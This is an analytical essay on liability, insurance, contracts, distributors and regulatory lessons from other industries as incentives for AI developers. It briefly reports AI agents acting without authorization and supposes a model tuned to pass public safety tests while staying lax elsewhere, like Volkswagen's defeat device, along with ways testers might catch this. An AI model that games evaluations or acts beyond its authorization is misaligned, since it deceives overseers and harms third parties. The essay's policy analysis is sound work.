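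Families must also show that the product caused the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so they often don't treat someone else's earlier conduct as the legal cause, though there are exceptions. Chat logs give these families an unusually detailed record of the conversations, but they aren't proof of what a teenager would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts could therefore be a serious defence even if its safeguards were poor.

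The usual standard of proof, "more likely than not," can make damages too low or too high. Suppose better safeguards would have saved 30 of 100 children who died, and nobody can tell which 30. Each family can prove only a 30% chance that the safeguards would have saved their child, so all 100 families lose and the developer pays nothing. If the safeguards would have saved 60 of the children, all 100 families could win, and the developer would also pay for the 40 deaths that the safeguards would not have prevented.

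Since January 2026, California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

Platform immunity comes from section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which a website is not legally the publisher of information that someone else provides. The immunity covers a social network that hosts a user's post, but it applies less clearly to a chatbot, because the developer's own model composes the answer. Character.AI did not rely on section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit. A section 230 defense would be stronger if a chatbot repeated text from another website, or if a user had written the description that made a character behave dangerously.

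A platform that hosts other people's material can still be liable for its own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat after a fatal crash, alleging that a feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that section 230 did not block the suit, because the claim concerned Snap's own design rather than what users posted. Plaintiffs can make a similar argument about a chatbot built to prolong conversations.

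### The case for strict liability

Most families suing over chatbots also have to show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Interest in removing that requirement, which would make developers strictly liable, grew in the autumn of 2026 after Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents acted without authorization. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

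The comparison with a tiger suits these agents fairly well. If an agent breaks into a business's computers, the business can't see how the developer trained or tested the agent, so it could struggle to prove negligence. Under strict liability, it would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage. The developer would also have a reason to run fewer risky agents, since even a carefully supervised one might do damage.

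The same rule would help the families in San Francisco much less. Their relatives used the product and may not count as third parties, and a developer could still dispute whether its chatbot caused a death. A broader rule covering harm to users could help these families, but it might also make chatbots refuse too much. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 1,000 injuries a year and causes 50. The developer would have to pay for the 50 without receiving anything for most of the 1,000, and might stop the chatbot from giving medical advice. Customers who value the advice could pay more for it, which would reduce this pressure somewhat, but a free service has no such income.

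Kahn reports three main objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Character.AI's bankruptcy supports the first objection, since making damages easier to win doesn't make a company able to pay them. Compulsory insurance could help cover what the company can't pay. Strict liability would work best for harms large enough to justify a lawsuit but too small to bankrupt the developer.

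The objection about open-weight models is harder to answer. Suppose a company gives away a model that people download 20 million times a year, and one download in a million leads to $5 million of harm. The company would owe $100 million a year for a product that earns it nothing directly. It cannot monitor how people use the model or recall the files, so its safest choice would be to stop releasing such models. Researchers and small businesses would lose a cheap alternative to the largest developers' services, while developers outside the courts' reach could keep releasing theirs.

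Supporters of strict liability can reply that the $100 million of harm is real and the victims pay for it if the developer does not. A compromise would hold the original developer liable for an unaltered model and make anyone who removed its refusals liable for the altered version. The original developer would not have to pay for harm caused by changes it did not make, but many people who alter models are anonymous or have little money. The compromise would also weaken the developer's incentive to make refusals harder to remove. A court could keep some of that incentive by holding the original developer liable if the developer had ignored a practical way to resist tampering.

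A developer that must pay for every accident will want more control over how people use its model, which could lead it to enter its customers' markets. If a bank's careless use of the model could cost the developer $50 million, the developer might charge the bank more, inspect its product, or offer its own financial service instead. Offering its own service could make accidents rarer if the developer understands the model better than the bank does, but it would also put the developer in competition with the bank and leave customers with less choice. Dividing liability according to who could have prevented the accident would reduce this pressure but lead to longer arguments in court.

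### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen a rule between negligence and full strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Negligence | EU directive | Full strict liability |
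|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | Carelessness, harm and cause | A defect, harm and cause | Harm and cause |
| If a careful developer's model hurts someone | The developer pays nothing | The developer generally pays if the model was defective | The developer pays |
| If the developer secretly shortened its tests | It pays if the victim can prove that this was careless and caused the harm | It pays if the model was defective, however long the tests were | It pays if the model caused the harm |

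A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the needs of its intended users. A chatbot for teenagers could therefore have to meet a higher standard than a coding tool for professionals.

The directive makes a defect easier to prove. Once a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the company can try to rebut this. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that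 the victim has shown to be likely.

These rules cover changes made after a product's release. While a developer controls the product, it remains responsible for defects introduced by its updates and for failing to provide safety updates. If it loosened a chatbot's suicide safeguards in an update and a user then came to harm, it could not escape liability on the grounds that the original version was safe. It also could not exclude liability through its terms of service, although a court may reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault.

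The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use for work. An invasion of privacy alone is not enough. A woman whose classmates made a fake nude of her would need to show a recognized psychological injury, and humiliation might not qualify. The directive also states that information is not a product, so developers may argue, as they have in America, that a complaint about a chatbot's answer concerns its content rather than the product.

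The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds an open-source model of this kind into a paid product is liable for defects in that product. It is less clear whether giving a model away to attract customers to a company's other services counts as a commercial activity, and courts may have to decide.

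A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless a country has removed this defence. It could help the developer of a new model with unexpected abilities, but it would be a weak defence for a company that switched off a filter it knew to be effective. Products on the market before the deadline stay under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most of the models Europeans use, though the first judgments may take years.

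## Insurers, business customers and distributors

An insurer can charge a careless developer more, a business customer can buy from a rival, and an app store or payment company can refuse to deal with the developer. None of them needs a new law to do this. Each acts mainly to protect its own money, so it protects other people only when their losses also cost it money.

### How a premium could reward a safeguard

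Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of owing $500 million in damages, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. Suppose also that an insurer adds 20% to its expected payout to cover its costs and profit. The insurer could then proceed in four steps.

1. Before it sells the policy, it tests the model and inspects the safeguard.
2. It quotes a premium of $12 million without the safeguard and $6 million with it.
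3. During the year, it checks that the safeguard is still running.
4. After an accident, it investigates and may refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms.

The developer saves $6 million by spending $3 million, so it keeps the safeguard. If the insurer couldn't see whether the safeguard was running, it would charge the same premium either way, and the developer would save $3 million by switching it off. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for. Insurers often make the customer pay the first part of any claim, but here that part would have to exceed $300 million to make the safeguard worth its cost to the developer.

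Because of moral hazard, insurance makes a developer safer only if the developer was taking too little care without it. A developer that could pay the $500 million itself would keep the safeguard without insurance, since it would expect to save $5 million in damages. A start-up with $100 million in assets would expect to save only $1 million, so it would go without the safeguard. Insurance would correct this, but the start-up has little reason to buy it, because going uninsured costs an expected $2 million a year, compared with $9 million for the premium and the safeguard together. Another party, such as a large customer or a legislature, would have to require the start-up to insure.

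### What insurers need

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases in which insurers succeeded or failed at reducing harm. Their success depends heavily on the law, what the insurer can measure and who profits when losses fall. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Insurance can encourage developers to keep safeguards only if developers are liable for the harm their models cause. An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can sue over, such as fake nudes that victims cannot trace to a model. Where fault is open to dispute, an insurer may also find lawyers cheaper than safeguards. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped investigators from sharing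 their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability and disclosure rules make this tactic less useful.

The insurer must also be able to measure the risk. Trout notes that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a nuclear power plant. But a developer may replace its model before the insurer has learned much about the old one. An insurer that cannot judge safeguards can still base premiums on revenue or number of users. Such premiums would discourage reckless expansion but give no discount for a better filter.

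Finally, the insurer has to profit from preventing losses. If it spends $2 million helping a developer stop attacks, a competing insurer can offer the safer developer a lower premium and take the customer. A specialized insurer with few competitors keeps more of the benefit. Policy size also matters. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

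### Whether the largest developers could pay

Trout tested whether AI companies are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) by considering a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, but many start-ups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain because they might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster.

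Those judgements rest on figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By June 2026 it was preparing to sell shares at a possible valuation above $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A $20 billion debt would be 2% of $1 trillion, although the disaster that caused the debt could also make the share price collapse.

Trout had expected inability to pay to be the main problem, but concluded that competition and overconfidence distort the largest developers' decisions at least as much. This conclusion rests partly on Trout's gut feeling that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That is weak evidence, but the comparison of assets with liabilities doesn't depend on it. The finding also applies only up to $20 billion, far below the cost of the worst catastrophes.

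### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, which could lead to disputes over claims. Many of these policies probably cover AI losses by default. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an AIUC report which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in this kind of cover, which nobody had priced. When insurers set premiums without considering AI, they cannot charge a firm less for using it safely.

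Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage and that more than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes similar wording for generative AI. Under such a clause, a business might lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that it had used AI.

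Insurers that have permission to exclude AI do not necessarily use it. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to exclude AI. In July 2026 a vice-president at Verisk, whose subsidiary publishes three standard generative AI exclusions, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the same article expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might cover AI for a higher premium because broad exclusions would put customers off.

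A blanket exclusion treats a bank with excellent filters the same as a bank with none, so neither has a reason to improve its filters to get cover. But it removes moral hazard, since an uninsured bank pays for its own accidents and may choose its AI model more carefully. When a firm is too poor to pay, the main effect is that its victims receive less compensation.

Specialist insurers come closer to the four-step model. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds that rate. Beazley asks about a customer's AI governance as a condition of cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million in cover per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. These limits may suit a firm that builds a customer service chatbot, but they are far too small to influence a developer facing claims in the billions.

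Insurers keep the limits low partly because many customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year, give or take $20 million. If one fault in a shared model would hit them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It would need vast reserves to cover the bad year.

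Someone must also check that a customer's safeguards exist. CSIS wants governments to license independent auditors and speed up work on auditing standards. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that nobody in such a scheme loses money when an audit is wrong. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers that have to pay claims would demand accurate ratings. The two proposals are compatible if the insurer, rather than the developer, chooses the auditor.

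### How developers insure themselves

OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Insurance Journal (2025), though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion test. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In that October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity. It also told investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurer that demanded more tests would therefore be asking Anthropic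 to do something it considers a commercial risk.

Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it adds no outside money or independent inspector, and it would be poorly placed to object if its parent wanted to remove a safety filter.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout's preferred alternative is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Developers would pay premiums based on their riskiness and level of activity. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), a later version of the proposal that Trout co-wrote, adds that the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research.

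If five equal members of a mutual insurer shared a $5 billion loss, each would pay $1 billion, so the four that had done nothing wrong would have had a strong reason to inspect the fifth beforehand. But the careless member would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, so without inspections and risk-based premiums a mutual could make developers less careful. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to give AI companies a similar reason to check on one another by making them share liability for one another's disasters. It suggests that they might then set up a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms have.

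A mutual could also avoid some of the antitrust risk that other agreements between developers face. The McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields US insurers from much of federal antitrust law, though not if they organize a boycott. The mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to insure a developer. A small developer's largest rivals might still write the standards it must meet and set its premiums.

The richest developers have the least need to join a mutual for catastrophes, because they can use captives instead. Trout therefore doubts that one will form without government encouragement. If none forms, Trout suggests a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks and barring them from using their own captives to do so.

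### What business customers can demand

Businesses have more reason than most individuals to care about reliability, since a faulty model can lose them money and customers. There is little direct evidence of how much this affects their choice of supplier. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, but those customers may have chosen it for its coding tools or prices. CSIS cites a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers show concern about AI risks, but a firm can buy insurance and still choose the least restricted model.

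Customers have persuaded developers to accept little of the risk in their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS found comparable terms at other developers. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and a model destroys data worth $5 million, the developer owes at most $200,000. The leading developers do protect customers against intellectual property claims, which gives developers a direct financial reason to prevent copyright infringement. The protection does not cover wrongful death, defamation or cyberattacks by an AI system.

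These terms leave much of the loss with the parties least able to prevent it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. CSIS reports that even very large customers often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell the most advanced models.

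Customers can check a model for common failures much more easily than for rare ones. A bank can run a model on 1,000 of its own past enquiries and count the wrong answers and needless refusals. But to be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the bank would have to observe about 30,000 uses without a failure. Like a rival developer, it also can't see the tests done before release. The broker Gallagher Re concluded, in an analysis cited by CSIS, that restricted access and outdated public tests had also left the insurance market unable to evaluate the most advanced models.

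A customer could leave part of this work to an insurer by buying only from developers with adequate cover. According to Trout, developers already need general liability and cyber policies to sell to most large businesses. If customers also required AI cover, the start-up in the earlier example would have a reason to buy it, provided the contract was worth more than the $7 million a year the start-up would save by staying uninsured.

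Business customers mostly demand protection for themselves. A law firm will want a model that doesn't invent court cases, but it has little reason to ask whether the same developer's image tool makes fake nudes of strangers. Some customers, such as the Pentagon, want fewer limits. In June 2026, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

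### App stores, payment companies and cloud hosts

App stores control most downloads to phones, payment companies handle subscriptions, and cloud hosts rent out the computers on which many models run. Any of them can hurt an AI service far more quickly than a court can. Suppose a service earns $1 million a month, including $800,000 through card payments and $100,000 from images of real people. It is better off banning those images if it thinks the chance of losing card payments over them is greater than one in eight.

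Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and pictures made with them. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and tightened its rules on images of real people. Its card processor withdrew in May anyway, because the site still allowed explicit AI images. Civitai kept explicit images but banned models and images depicting real people, telling users the ban was necessary to continue talks with other payment companies.

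Civitai also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, but platforms had another year to comply with that law's removal rules, so the law cannot fully explain the timing or breadth of the change. The outcome also shows that a payment company's power is limited. Civitai lost its card processor rather than give up all explicit material, but it did give up images of real people to find a replacement.

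Distributors have less leverage over large developers. App stores take a commission on many subscriptions, so removing a popular chatbot would cost them money too, and Grok stayed in Apple's store throughout its scandal. Amazon and Google also have a financial interest in Anthropic, since they rent computing power to it and have invested in it. xAI runs its own data centre, so a cloud host has little leverage over it. None of these companies can cut off access to a model already on someone's own computer. They have the most power over small commercial services, including nudification apps, which the European Commission questioned app stores about in December 2026.

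Critics object that nobody elected these companies and that they remove lawful material along with the harmful. Civitai's ban covered a harmless caricature of a politician as well as a model built to make fake nudes of an actress. A payment company has little reason to distinguish between the two, because it loses almost nothing by cutting off a small website and risks a scandal by keeping it. The website may have no way to appeal. CSIS raises a similar concern about insurers, which set safety standards but have to consider only their own losses, not the public interest.

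CSIS replies that legislation is often politically impossible or out of date by the time it passes, while insurers can keep up with the technology. The same argument supports action by payment companies when the material is plainly illegal or its victims need help quickly, since Ofcom had not ruled on Grok after eleven months. The argument is much weaker for lawful images, where a slow public decision may be better than a fast private one. Payment companies could answer part of the objection by publishing their rules, warning services before cutting them off and allowing appeals. They could still act immediately against images of child abuse.

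## Evidence from other industries

Most of these incentives are too new in AI for anyone to have measured their effects. Regulators of drugs, factories, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have used similar ones for decades, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Why drug makers rarely race to the bottom

A drug company can gain a lot by reaching the market before its rivals, yet few skip safety trials to get there. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures than AI developers do, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers' choices. They did not measure these separately and said some unidentified factor might explain the difference.

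Comparing drugs with dietary supplements suggests that requiring approval before sale matters more than the threat of lawsuits or lost customers. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts trial evidence that it is safe and effective, so a company that skips the trials earns nothing from the drug. Dietary supplements need no such approval. Customers can sue supplement makers or stop buying from them, but the FDA has repeatedly found undeclared prescription drugs in weight-loss products. The comparison is imperfect because many supplement makers are small and hard to sue.

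Since the late 1980s, American law has largely shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits, and a federal fund compensates injured people. The makers still run large trials because they need regulatory approval.

Liability matters more once a drug is on sale. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. A trial of a few thousand patients can miss a rare danger, and the risk of such a settlement gives a company reason to keep looking for one after approval. Reputation probably works mainly through doctors and hospitals, since patients can't test a drug themselves. Insurance is likely to matter least for the largest companies, which can pay most claims from their own funds.

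Approval would be harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A drug remains the same molecule for years, while a developer can change a model overnight. The FDA can also measure whether patients who took a drug did better than those who took a placebo, but a model that one customer uses to write software and another uses for medical advice has no equivalent single outcome. Someone who wants an unapproved drug has to find an illegal seller, but anyone can download an altered model for free.

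### What random inspections achieved

California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The ranges of uncertainty were wide, at 2.1% to 17.7% for injuries and 8.3% to 51.3% for costs. They found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or were more likely to close.

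The regulator used a lottery, but the economists had no list of the firms that took part in it, so they had to find comparison firms themselves by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. For this reason, the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rated the causal evidence as moderate. It treated the similar injury trends in both groups before the inspections as reassuring.

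The same economists later studied a federal programme, and this time they knew who had entered the lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarizes the results for 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) then published a higher estimate for the programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

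| | California | Federal trial | Federal programme, 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries counted | All compensation claims | Those that kept someone off work | Serious injuries |
| Period after inspection | Varies (data from 1996 to 2006) | Inspection year and the next three | Five years |
| Reduction | 9.4% | 4% (3% across all workplaces chosen) | 9% |
| Injuries avoided per inspection | Not given | 0.8 | 2.4 |

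The federal trial's result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). It probably understates the effect, because within three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The economists tried to correct for this in other estimates, which may help explain the higher 2023 figure. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,300 per serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

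Inspections can therefore make firms somewhat safer without visibly harming their business. This would be harder to show for AI. The economists could count injured workers' compensation claims, but nobody keeps a comparable record of people harmed by fake images or bad medical advice. An employer that fits a guard to a saw will also probably leave it there, whereas a developer could loosen a filter soon after the inspectors left. Assessors who stay inside the company would be more likely to notice the change.

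Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most. An AI regulator could inspect every leading developer, so it would need this kind of targeting mainly for the thousands of firms that build products on those developers' models.

### Fines that change other firms' behaviour

Regulators cannot visit every firm, so they rely heavily on general deterrence, in which punishing one firm deters others. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes Shimshack and Michael Ward's study of 217 pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced water pollution violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined.

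One fine reduced violations among a state's mills by about two-thirds in the next year and about 27% in the year after. If the mills would otherwise have committed 30 violations a year, they would commit about 10 in the first year and 22 in the second. Larger fines deterred more, while notices of violation without a fine had little effect.

Raising potential fines seems to achieve less. In another study Shimshack reviewed, potential penalties for hazardous waste violations rose 10- to 20-fold, but the chance of a violation fell by only about 15%. A survey of 233 firms may explain why: 89% of respondents could recall a penalty against another firm, and 63% had taken some environmental action after hearing of one, but many could not say how large the penalty was. This fits the judges' view, reported by Becker, that certainty deters better than severity.

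In a later review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) found consistent evidence that enforcement deters both the targeted firm and others, and that it reduces emissions as well as violations. However, many of the pollution studies rely on figures that plants report themselves. Shimshack describes one case in which serious violations fell as states spent more on the environment, but record-keeping violations rose, possibly because some firms had stopped reporting their offences.

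Publicity can also deter violations. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) describes research by Matthew Johnson, an economist who also worked on the inspection studies. The federal workplace regulator issued a press release whenever a penalty exceeded about $40,000 to $45,000, so Johnson could study the effect of publicity around that cutoff. After a press release, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. One press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections, but only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity helped workers demand improvements. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but their skills are scarce and they can leave for a rival, which may give them similar influence.

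A first large fine could affect AI developers quickly, since there are few leading firms and their lawyers follow one another's cases. But neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had imposed one over Grok after eleven months. Other developers would also have to be able to work out from the fine what to change. A paper mill can compare its discharge with a legal limit, but a developer may struggle to tell whether its filter is better than the one that led to the fine.

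### Volkswagen's emissions software

A firm that knows what an official test looks like can build a product that complies only during the test. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When they decided that they could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers, they wrote software that recognized the test's published driving pattern. The software let the emissions controls work properly during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

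Volkswagen's engineers faced the same conflict as an AI developer whose customers dislike its filters. At least one competitor seems to have handled it better, since Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that a BMW diesel met its emissions targets on the road.

Volkswagen's required checks on cars already in use did not reveal the cheating, and neither did the EPA's own tests, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen employees then misled regulators for more than 18 months.

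The EPA blocked US sales of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels by refusing to certify them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. Volkswagen put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion, DW reported. A German court sentenced two former managers to prison.

A loss of €30 billion would deter most cheating if managers expected it. A scheme worth €3 billion would pay only if the chance of such a loss was below one in ten. But earlier cases had cost carmakers far less. In 1998 Honda settled accusations over similar devices for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million, and the EPA had made a similar accusation against Volkswagen in 1973. Managers also bear little of a company's loss. Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed to pay the company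 €11.2 million, less than 0.04% of its loss, in a settlement that a German court has since questioned (Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025)).

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the Volkswagen emissions scandal also reduced the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%. If customers judged AI developers as a group in the same way, each developer would have a reason to report a careless rival early. But a careful developer would also benefit less from its own good reputation.

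A developer could copy Volkswagen by training a model to refuse the prompts in well-known public tests while leaving it lax elsewhere. To catch this, testers could use unpublished prompts and ordinary customer accounts, much as the researchers tested the cars on the road. They would have to work quickly, because a developer can replace a chatbot before a second team repeats the test, whereas Volkswagen's cars stayed on the road for years and anyone could test them again. Volkswagen also used a software update to improve its cheating in cars it had already sold, telling regulators that the update would fix durability and emissions problems. A regulator may therefore need developers to keep old versions of their models and a record of every change.

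AI testers also have no standard as definite as a nitrogen oxide limit. The university's finding was hard to dismiss because the law set a numerical limit and the researchers had an instrument to measure emissions against it. A developer accused of having weak filters can dispute which prompts are fair and how many failures are too many.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing needed official approval for its aircraft, sold them to expert customers, and had a reputation for safety to protect. In December 2010 its main rival, Airbus, announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded in 2011 by fitting larger engines to its existing 737 rather than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to data from a single sensor. Many pilots did not know the software existed. The software contributed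 to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people.

A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. It also criticized the aviation regulator for leaving much of the safety certification to Boeing's employees. The committee's conclusion about causes is a judgement based on documents and interviews, not a measured effect. Boeing had competed with Airbus for decades without a comparable disaster, which suggests that competition did the most damage where the regulator relied on the company's own account.

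American authorities grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than a typical fine. The courts have been less severe. In November 2025 a judge dropped the criminal case at the government's request, though he disagreed with the request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing's problems continued despite its heavy losses, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety failures that led to the accident, but a Delaware court dismissed the suit (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

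AI regulators risk depending on companies in the same way, because developers design many of their own safety tests and understand their models better than any official does. A government could order a developer to switch off a hosted model even faster than it could ground a fleet, but it could not recall an open-weight model. Investigators can usually recover flight recorders after a crash and establish its cause, but it is much harder to establish why a chatbot caused harm from its logs.

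### Nuclear power's capped liability

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has combined compulsory insurance for American nuclear plants with a cap on what the industry can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover:

- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor.

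Together these provide about $16.3 billion per accident, and Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that. In exchange for the cap, reactor owners accept all liability to the public, so victims do not have to work out which of several companies to sue. Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

The second layer works much like the mutual insurer that Trout proposed for AI developers, with the same strength and weakness. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. But if a single reactor caused $90 billion of damage, its owner would pay about $166 million, less than 0.2% of the total, although it would probably also lose the plant.

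Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion according to media reports, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the system pays victims reliably and quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and no accident has yet needed the second layer. Because the law covers every commercial plant, researchers have no uncapped plants to compare against to tell whether the cap made owners less careful.

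Two studies of American nuclear reactors found no evidence that competition made them less safe. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that remained under price regulation, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later re-analysis, found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant without the data for 2008 and 2009.

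Hausman thinks competing owners took care because a safety incident could shut a profitable nuclear plant for months. That incentive depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and it might fail at a plant that is about to close anyway. The studies measured fires, unplanned shutdowns and similar events because meltdowns are too rare to compare. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a regulator that could suspend a profitable model after a minor incident, though a developer close to bankruptcy would have less future profit to protect.

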